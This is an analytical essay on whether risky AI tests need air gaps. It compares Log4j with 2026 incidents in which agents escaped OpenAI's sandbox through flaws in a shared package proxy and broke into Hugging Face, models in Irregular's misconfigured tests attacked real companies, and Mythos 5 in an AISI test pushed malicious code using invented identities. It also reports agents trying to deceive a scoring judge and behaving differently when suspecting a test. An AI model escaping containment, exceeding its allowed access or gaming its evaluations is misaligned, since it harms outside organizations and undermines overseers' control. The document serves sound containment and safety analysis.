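In 2021, the Log4j attackers were outsiders trying to run code on other people's machines. A model in a risky test starts inside, on a computer the testers give it, so it can already run code but lacks a way out. A flaw in the test machine's own software may therefore help it little, while a flaw in a server between that machine and the internet could help it a great deal.

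Outbound filtering is also less effective against an attacker already inside the network. A Log4Shell victim had to contact a server that the attacker controlled, usually on the internet, and an outbound block cut that connection. In a model test, the attacker would be the model, which controls a machine on the internal network. If a shared server had a similar flaw, it could fetch the model's code from that machine without going through the internet filter. The filter would still separate the compromised server from the internet, but a package proxy needs permission to get through the filter, and whoever controls the proxy may be able to use that permission.

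The laboratory has one advantage in that a model in a test has to find a flaw in the few systems it can reach, whereas attackers in 2021 could search hundreds of millions of devices for vulnerable ones. Log4j was so widely used that many organizations had a problem, but that does not make any one test environment easier to escape from.

A flaw in a shared component can help an attacker get out of a system as well as into one. This gives supporters of the argument a good reply to the objection that the 2021 attackers were breaking in, whereas a model under test would be breaking out. *Log4shell* concludes that libraries such as Log4j can act as a "conduit" between an organization's most protected systems and its most exposed ones. A logging library processes whatever text reaches it, whether from a stranger on the internet or from a model on the test machine. Premise 2 therefore holds as long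 as the component handles input from the attacker's side, as a proxy serving a test machine does. The July 2026 escape through OpenAI's package proxy supports the premise even more directly, because the attacker started inside.

The reply does not support premise 3, that the models under test can find and use such flaws. A human engineer reported Log4Shell, and the Log4j record from 2021 and 2022 contains no evidence about what an AI model could have done. Anthropic's scans and the July escape are evidence on that point, but their strength does not depend on the Log4j flaw.

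The Log4j case is also not evidence for or against premise 4, that nothing short of an air gap lowers the risk enough. Defenders in 2021 were not trying to keep a capable attacker inside a network, and the Clemson researchers did not compare how well an air gap and a filtered connection would do that. Someone could accept everything known about Log4Shell and still reasonably choose either one for a model test.

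## The package proxy that failed at OpenAI in July 2026

The July 2026 escape through OpenAI's package proxy is the known case that most closely matches the argument for air gaps. It is also the main evidence for premise 3, that the models under test can find and use flaws the software's users don't know about.

### One proxy for every run

OpenAI gave each test or training task its own container, a closed workspace with its own files and network settings. The containers for the *ExploitGym* hacking test had no direct internet access. To install packages, agents used Artifactory, a package proxy written by another company, JFrog, that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Every agent could reach this one service, and many logged in with the same account. Artifactory could connect to the internet, but only "for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages," according to OpenAI's *The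 Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had chosen to use a proxy for safety and reliability reasons. In its technical report, OpenAI says it designed its network controls to prevent unapproved connections and track what each model did online. It says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes the proxy as one of the sandbox's main permitted routes to the internet. The sandbox was therefore not air-gapped, so the escape is not evidence that air gaps fail. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", and some commentary wrongly treated it as air-gapped.

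OpenAI had put a lot of work into the sandbox itself. The technology news site The Stack found a July 1 talk in which OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj recommended running each agent in a small virtual machine, which is harder to break out of than an ordinary container. He also warned that a model might try to take over its system because it was too eager to help. OpenAI later said it had "tested and validated" the sandbox used in the July tests.

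On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, the package proxy. The controls worked as designed but helped little once the proxy was vulnerable, as expected under premise 2.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs of trouble appeared during ordinary training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After trying for a long time to find a solution, the agent tried and failed to reach the documents through the proxy. By May 26, other agents had reached the internet through the proxy.

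An internal team noticed some of this unapproved internet access in late May. OpenAI says that it did not yet understand what the access meant for containment, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour was.

These early escapes are a problem for the usual argument, which concludes only that risky tests need air gaps. That conclusion doesn't cover an agent filling in a spreadsheet, which is not a hacking test. If a laboratory had air-gapped its hacking tests but left its training runs on a shared proxy, similar models would still have had the same way out.

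On June 26, agents in an *ExploitGym* test used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that agents were using the proxy to reach other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The run continued for another week. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. When staff investigated on July 5, they found the compromise and took the proxy offline. Over that day and the next, they removed the shared account from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted what agents could request and put a rebuilt proxy into service. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company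 believed it had fixed the problem.

### From the rebuilt proxy to Hugging Face

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
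| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt proxy failed on July 6. The agents first succeeded just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the new proxy went into service. They used a different flaw, which was also unknown to JFrog.

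At Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. In a July update, OpenAI said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, after finding the login details exposed online.

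Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had locked the agents out by July 13. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eleven days after the first outside connection, and concerned a separate intrusion in which agents were attacking OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the two intrusions on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere.

### Why the repair did not close the route

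The repair of July 5 and 6 removed the flaw that agents had used to take control of Artifactory, but it did not change the network's layout. Agents could still reach a shared server that could reach the internet, so a second flaw in that server was enough to give them internet access again.

OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that its agents used between June 26 and July 13, although not all of them gave the agents internet access. JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between July 27 and August 28, compared with 20 in the four and a half years before that. Many of the 43 flaws would not have helped an agent escape, and the increase is partly because people and models were searching harder. Even so, an operator who had fixed every known flaw on July 6 was probably still running software with dozens of unknown ones. A 0.5% chance of a usable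 flaw may be a fair guess for a typical component, but it would have been far too low for Artifactory.

JFrog, which makes the proxy, argues instead in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. It praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Speed does matter for JFrog's other customers. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), attacks on one Artifactory flaw were reported within days of its publication on August 28, and by September 11 CISA had listed three Artifactory flaws as known to be exploited.

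Fast patching did much less to protect the test environment. OpenAI repaired its proxy within about two days of the outage, and the agents needed about two days to get through the repaired version. Patching the first flaw faster would not have stopped them from using the second, which had no patch. JFrog partly accepts this, since it advises customers to add more layers of defence and to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach.

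The rebuild also could not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI says it trained the research agents involved in the July incident during the weeks when the proxy was giving agents unintended internet access. When it reviewed one of the training runs for the model behind these agents, it found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. Some of this probing helped them complete tasks, so training rewarded it. The model had therefore practised looking for ways around restrictions, which may help explain why the second escape took so little time.

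### How many agents took part

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI for six days without pay. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the *ExploitGym* runs that began on July 7. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking safeguards off.

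The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and they cannot rule out that the agents deliberately deceived them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the researchers say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore good estimates rather than exact counts.

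At most a few percent of the agents took part, but a risky test can fail even if very few runs find a way out. If each run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 runs would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The real runs were not independent, because agents passed on what they found. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have managed alone.

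The agents also had far more computing power than most risky tests use. JFrog puts the total for the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, equivalent to 12,500 AI chips running continuously for ten days. A single agent with a two-hour limit, as in the published *ExploitGym* experiments, has much less opportunity to find an unknown flaw in a proxy.

### The tasks that nobody had solved

The 898 *ExploitGym* tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. These make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some may be impossible, since Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw.

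OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked on a task without success, the more likely they were to look for a way around it. Many obtained the correct flag by cheating but did not expect that to be enough, because they had read the *ExploitGym* paper, in which an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the judge. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers.

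OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not improve any scores.

One response is to remove impossible tasks from the test, which should reduce attacks if agents attack their surroundings because they are stuck. The agents' instructions also matter. When OpenAI later repeated *ExploitGym* with the instructions and supporting software that its customers' models use, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

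These changes are worth making because they would make attempts rarer. But premise 3 is about what models can do, and agents that try less often still have the ability. It is also hard to guarantee that every task is solvable, which OpenAI attributes to faults in its systems and the scale of its training. In May, agents looked for a way out because a few files were missing.

### An ordinary failure of network separation?

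In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), security engineer Marius Horatau calls the incident a "classic security isolation/segregation failure" and thinks it shows little about AI. OpenAI put hostile code in separate containers and then connected all of them to one server with internet access. Horatau argues that engineers have known for decades that sandboxes fail, so they design systems such as web browsers on the assumption that an attacker will get out of the first layer, but that OpenAI did not do this. In his view, most of what the company presents as evidence of its models' ability resulted from both the models and a badly designed environment.

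He has a strong case on the design. Artifactory was supposed to help keep agents off the internet, but agents that should have been separate could also affect one another through it. The shared account made this worse because Artifactory could not distinguish many of the runs. Once agents controlled the proxy, they had overcome both the separation between runs and the separation from the internet, which made this a common-cause failure. OpenAI now largely agrees, and says that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls because no single one is fully reliable.

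Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, made a similar criticism soon after the disclosure. He told The Stack that giving agents a live proxy was "entirely unnecessary", because they could have asked people or other agents outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI had left any way out, since high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Keirstead suspected that nobody had been monitoring the environment. However, according to the later report, a tool raised an alarm on June 27 and staff let the run continue.

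Horatau's argument is a weaker reason to disregard the models' ability, because the escape required both the poor design and the models' skill. The design gave agents an opportunity, but they could reach the open internet only after finding a flaw that made the proxy forward their requests. Neither JFrog nor the many other companies that used the product knew about that flaw. A less capable model in the same environment might have spent the whole test stuck behind the proxy, as the agent of May 8 did.

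The incident therefore confirms premise 3, at least for the most capable models when a laboratory runs many of them for a long time. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in widely used commercial software and used these flaws against a company that was trying to contain the agents. The incident is much weaker evidence about a short test of an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in July, but the internal research model did most of the work, so the incident does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol would have escaped without that model.

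Horatau's diagnosis matters more for premise 4. If an ordinary design mistake caused the failure, an ordinary correction might be enough, and a laboratory might not need to remove every connection. The incident cannot settle this, because OpenAI did not have a well-separated network for the agents to test. OpenAI tightened its network controls afterwards, which slowed its research somewhat. The METR and Redwood researchers cannot settle the question either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked.

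### How the case compares with Log4j

Log4j was far more widespread than Artifactory, which its maker says more than 7,500 development teams use. The agents needed only the one copy they could reach, but Artifactory's popularity mattered later, when outside attackers began to exploit flaws in Artifactory at other organizations.

In both cases, the people running the software didn't know about the flaw. But most Log4Shell attacks came after a fix existed, so organizations that upgraded quickly avoided them. At OpenAI, the agents that discovered the flaws also exploited them. They were using the second route out before JFrog, the software's maker, knew about it. JFrog published its first advisories on July 27, two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

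The two cases differ most in what the organizations knew about the software they were running. In December 2021, organizations spent weeks searching for a library they had never knowingly installed. OpenAI had chosen Artifactory, ran it on its own servers and had rebuilt it two days before the escape. A complete list of its software components would have included Artifactory, so following the best-known lesson of Log4j, that organizations should know what their software contains, would not have prevented the July incident.

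The agents at OpenAI got out through the most obvious component, the package proxy, which was meant to connect to the internet. People who cite Log4j usually have in mind a small, forgotten component that exposes an entire network. The argument for air gaps does not depend on such hidden dependencies, although they add to the risk.

The attack also came from inside the network, whereas Log4Shell attacks came from outside. OpenAI had the kind of outbound block that stopped Log4Shell attacks, but it had made an exception for the proxy because the test machines needed packages. The Clemson researchers had recommended a similar exception for update servers. Such an exception suits a company defending itself against strangers on the internet, but it is riskier when the attacker is already inside and can spend days trying to break into the trusted machine.

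Artifactory runs on Java, so Log4Shell might have affected it, but it did not. In *GENERAL*, a notice that JFrog published two days after the first Log4j fix, Gloege (2021) told customers that Artifactory did not use the vulnerable part of Log4j and that its version of Java blocked the loading of code from remote servers by default. Customers did not have to do anything. A laboratory that checked its package proxy for Log4Shell that week would have correctly found it safe from that flaw, but the check could not have shown whether the proxy was safe to place between a capable model and the internet.

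## Tests that reached real systems without a software flaw

The agents that escaped through OpenAI's package proxy needed a flaw in its software. In other tests during 2026, models attacked strangers' systems over internet connections that were already open. The testers had left some of these connections open by mistake and had opened one deliberately.

Ciaran Martin, a member of the SANS panel and the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws this distinction in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He thinks people have wrongly lumped the incidents together. Press coverage has added to the confusion. For example, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models "broke out" of their environment, although they had only used an open connection.

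### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. It began on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, when it saw signs that models had been online. On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations.

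All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines had a live connection, and neither company knew.

In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's network. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's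 application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with an open internet connection could be far higher. The 141,006 are runs in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and many of them may have had no open connection.

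Anthropic says the models used basic methods and did not find or exploit any complex flaws. They needed much less skill than the agents that found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's proxy.

### One supplier and four laboratories

Anthropic was one of several customers affected. In August, OpenAI said that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, again because the site shared a fictional company's name. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that a Meta model got online and hacked an organization because of an error by Irregular. Google disclosed its case last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes all four laboratories' breaches to a single issue.

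The Irregular case resembles Log4j because four competing developers relied on the same supplier, so one error exposed them all. But they shared a testing service, so a list of the software components in each laboratory's systems would not have revealed the problem.

Accounts differ on what the error was. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Anthropic also described a misconfiguration, but attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), an unnamed source said the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not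 fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

The right remedy depends on which version is correct. If someone forgot a setting, Irregular's staff could have caught the error by trying to reach the internet from a test machine. If Irregular intended the connection, its staff would have seen nothing wrong with the result of that check, and only the company that expected the connection to be closed would have recognised a problem.

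### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) intentionally gave its agents internet access in a July 2026 hacking test and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed the access to download tools, and the Institute wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

The Institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided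 because of alert people rather than any technical barrier.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, the Institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The sandbox kept the agents away from the Institute's other systems, as intended, but was not designed to protect anyone else. Willison was surprised that the Institute had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought someone should have been monitoring it from the start.

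The Institute said that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough. It also gave faulty instructions in some runs, which led agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. However, some agents that had everything they needed also went beyond those limits.

### Whether newer models behave better

The Institute and Anthropic published analyses of the incident on October 23. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty in Mythos 5's conduct. The Institute's researchers examined whether the model had attacked because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise.

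To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the worst run from just before the model submitted its malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Another program simulated the internet, so nothing could reach real people. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

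With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. With all 16 pieces, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. The explicit instruction therefore worked far better than facts from which the model could have inferred what to do. Still, three in 25 is a high failure rate when failures harm a stranger.

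The same researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had already warned about this increase in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The finding that newer models attack less therefore applies to Anthropic's models but not to OpenAI's.

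Even for Anthropic's models, the cause of the improvement is uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the Institute over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains it. In its September study of the Irregular incidents, Anthropic suggested that changes in training had reduced the biased reasoning behind such attacks, and offered some evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models suspected their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it does not. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might act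 differently on the real internet.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulated challenge, which a model could solve only by going outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Those two newer models had rates of 1% or less in the Institute's simulations. This range is too wide for a laboratory to use these figures to decide how much containment a new model needs. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

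### What would have prevented each case

| Remedy | Flaw: OpenAI's proxy | Mistake: Irregular's environments | Choice: the Institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better-checked proxy | Possibly, but agents also got through the repaired one | No, because the models had a direct connection | No, because the agents had open access |
| A verified disconnection | No, because direct access was already blocked | Yes | Yes, but the testers wanted a connection |
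| A physical gap | Yes | Yes, if someone had made sure it was there | Yes, but it would have been a different test |
| Different behaviour by the model | Yes, and most agents did not join the attack | Yes, but the one model that stopped had already broken in | Yes, and 34 of 43 Mythos 5 runs stayed within limits |

Better model behaviour would have prevented all three cases, but it is the hardest remedy to guarantee. At Irregular, the research model stopped its attack, which at first looked like progress. When Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

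Anthropic also changed its view of how much the models were at fault. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' outputs had described their environment as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It still thought none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

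Martin suggests monitoring as another remedy because he sees the lack of it as the failure common to all these cases. Monitoring that could stop a run immediately might have prevented much of the harm at Irregular, where the error went unnoticed from January to July. But an alarm alone is not enough. OpenAI's staff received one in June and let the test continue.

### Why Log4j is a poor reason for a good precaution

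Flawless software would not have prevented the incidents at Irregular or the Institute, so looking for hidden flaws like the one in Log4j would not have helped. Of the publicly known cases, one involved a flaw in a dependency, while a single mistake affected four developers. These cases are too few to show which route is more common, but they show that Log4j illustrates only part of the problem.

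The Irregular incidents also make the case for isolation simpler. The argument from Log4j depends on a hidden flaw, a component that connects the test to the outside, and a model able to find and use the flaw. The Irregular incidents required only a model that could hack and a connection that nobody had closed. Isolation is therefore worthwhile even for models that could never have found a way through OpenAI's proxy, including the early version of Opus 4.6 that attacked real systems in January.

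This supports isolation in general more than air gaps in particular. An ordinary network block would have stopped the models at Irregular if someone had switched it on and tested it. An air gap has the advantage that nobody can open it by forgetting a setting, but a network that blocks all outbound traffic by default offers much the same protection against that mistake.

### Where an air gap is no cure

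An air gap would prevent any test that needs the internet. The Institute allowed access partly for tools, which it could have supplied from an offline snapshot, and partly for everything else a human attacker finds online, which it could not have fully reproduced. Anthropic also accepts that some tests may need a connection. For those tests, the question is whether the results justify the risk to outsiders. The Institute now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

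A rule requiring air gaps also doesn't settle who has to disconnect the machines. Anthropic already expected Irregular's environments to have no internet access. If the companies had agreed on an air gap, each could still have assumed that the other had arranged it. They needed a named person to try connecting to the internet before the test began, knowing that the attempt was supposed to fail. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

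Tests run by outside partners are also hard to air-gap in practice. Anthropic's new rules for these tests still allow the test environment one outside network connection, to the model itself. Under the official US definition, that connection means the environment is not air-gapped, even if the partner has closed all others. To create an air gap, the two organizations would have to put the model and its targets on the same sealed network, by moving either the model to the partner or the test to the developer.

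## What an air gap stops and what it lets through

The official US definition of an air gap requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. The wording comes from a glossary for internet engineers. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. CNSS (2015), the committee that sets security rules for US government networks holding classified information, adopted the wording unchanged. NIST, the US standards agency, includes the committee's terms in its online *Glossary* but warns readers not to treat the definitions there as "official" for any particular industry. An AI laboratory that calls a test air-gapped may therefore mean something looser.

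The definition does not mention wireless links. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and issuers of website certificates agree on security rules, discussed adding wireless links to the definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that people might think switching wireless off in software was enough. He expected that crossing an air gap would require a physical change that leaves evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. This standard is useful for AI tests because anyone in the room can see a cable, while Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months.

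### Six degrees of isolation

A test machine with direct internet access can contact any address online. Filtered access uses a firewall or gateway to limit the machine to approved destinations. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that run factories and power plants, notes that operators differ considerably in how they control outbound traffic. It advises them to consider making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones.

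However, a model may be able to misuse an approved destination. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave some workloads a web cache, a centrally controlled service intended for fetching internet content. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents also used it to publish, by creating a repository on Hugging Face on May 26.

A package proxy narrows the approved list to one internal server, but that server still makes live requests to the internet. With an offline snapshot, the internal server holds a fixed copy of the packages and has no permission to fetch more, so a model that takes it over can't use it to reach the internet. However, the test machines are still on a network that connects to the internet somewhere. Firewall rules have to block that route, and other shared services may offer a way around them.

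OpenAI's new rules give high-risk workloads something between a proxy and a snapshot. These workloads must have no direct or indirect internet access and may use only a cached service, behind two independent layers of network controls. But OpenAI can allow other research work to fetch live content through the same service, case by case, which suggests that the service itself still has an internet connection.

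A data diode passes data in only one direction. Industrial operators can use one to let data out of a plant and nothing in, which protects machinery from an attack on the office network. A laboratory testing a dangerous model needs the reverse, with packages coming in and nothing going out. The test machine cannot request packages, so staff must decide in advance what to send. A data diode is not an air gap under Shirey's definition, because it physically connects the two sides and can transfer data automatically.

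The table below shows which arrangements would have stopped each failure. It assumes that each barrier works as designed and that the test machine has no other link. "Log4Shell" means an attack by an outsider, like those in 2021, on a vulnerable machine behind the barrier.

| Degree of isolation | Log4Shell | The flaw in OpenAI's proxy | Irregular's misconfigured test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct internet | No. The machine can fetch the attacker's code | No. Agents would not have needed a flaw | No. This was the actual condition |
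| Filtered access | Usually. The attacker's server is not on the list | Not reliably. Agents can misuse approved destinations | Mostly. The companies' sites would not be on the list, but a package registry might be |
| Package proxy | Usually, unless the proxy has the flaw and can reach the attacker | No. This was the actual condition | Probably. The models used only basic methods |
| Offline snapshot on a connected network | Yes. Firewall rules block the request for code | Yes for this route, though other shared services remain | Yes. The rules block direct access |
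| One-way transfer inwards | Yes. Malicious text can arrive, but no request can leave | Yes. A compromised server cannot send anything out | Yes. The machine cannot contact anyone outside |
| Full physical separation | Yes. No request can leave | Yes. No server connects the two sides | Yes. There is no connection to leave open |

An offline snapshot would have closed the route that mattered in each case. The stricter arrangements mainly protect against mistakes and forgotten routes. Irregular's customers also believed that its environments were isolated, so it is a large assumption that isolation will work as designed. A person can get firewall rules wrong, and a compromised service might be able to change them. OpenAI now has controls meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. With a data diode or an air gap, someone would have to add or move hardware to open a route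 by mistake.

### What staff still have to carry in

An air-gapped test needs nearly everything a connected one needs. Staff have to bring the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the test tasks, the target programs and the software that runs them into the enclave, the sealed group of machines where the test takes place. That software has the same dependencies inside the enclave as outside. A snapshot of Java packages made on December 8, 2021 would have contained Log4Shell, and so would every later test that used the snapshot.

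Widely used software can still hide serious flaws inside an air gap, so premise 1 holds. Premise 2 no longer applies, because it requires a component that can reach the outside. A flaw in the enclave's package server may give the model control of that server, but the server has no connection to the outside.

The same is true of planted code. If staff had copied TanStack's packages during the May worm attack, they could have carried the worm into the enclave. The worm could have collected credentials there but could not have sent them to its operators. Staff would still have had to clean up the enclave and take care over what they carried out of it.

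### Separated networks that malware has reached

Removable media have carried malware into separated networks many times. In 2010, William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, confirmed that a flash drive had introduced malware into classified US military networks in 2008. "We did not think our classified networks could be penetrated," Lynn said, according to CHDS, a homeland security centre at the Naval Postgraduate School. Someone in the Middle East had used the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. By definition, an air gap allows people to move data by hand, so the malware could cross without anyone connecting the two networks.

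Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) describes the malware as a relatively unsophisticated worm. Lynn attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that people involved were not convinced. If they were right and the infection was an accident, the case is more worrying, because it would mean malware can cross an air gap without anyone intending it to.

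Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In 2021, the Slovak security company ESET analysed 17 malware frameworks built to attack air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet. The frameworks had appeared over 15 years, four of them in 2020, and all of them used USB drives, according to SecurityWeek.

The figure of 17 counts malware families rather than break-ins, and one family may have infected many networks or very few. It also leaves out the air-gapped networks that attackers never reached, so nobody can work out a failure rate from it. It does show that well-resourced attackers consider air-gapped networks worth the effort and sometimes succeed.

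Attackers have since targeted other air-gapped systems. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that built two separate sets of tools for air-gapped systems in five years, which ESET considered unusual. The group's targets included a South Asian embassy in Belarus and, from 2022 to 2024, a European government organization. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group stole data. *APT37 hackers use new malware to breach air-gapped networks* (Toulas, February 2026) reports that another group also used removable drives.

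The Japanese army's case, which became public in June 2026, shows how long an infection can last. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that the army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024, six of which carried malware. Nobody noticed until February 2025, when a soldier reported a slow computer. By then, staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

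An air gap depends heavily on the people who carry things across it. The army required staff to scan outside drives on receipt and during use, but Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language report *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель*, says that the military broke its own security rules. Similarly, the companies in the Irregular case relied on a precaution that was not in place.

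### How far the record applies to a model under test

In all these cases, the malware came from outside the air gap, whereas a model under test starts inside it. They are therefore direct evidence about planted code in software that staff bring in, but only indirect evidence about a model escaping.

Some data left isolated systems in the espionage cases, but human operators had built the malware to extract it and were waiting outside to receive it. A model in an air-gapped test would normally have nobody outside working for it. It would have to get something harmful into the material that staff carry out, and someone would then have to run or act on it. This is much harder than sending requests through a proxy, and the model could not retry thousands of times an hour.

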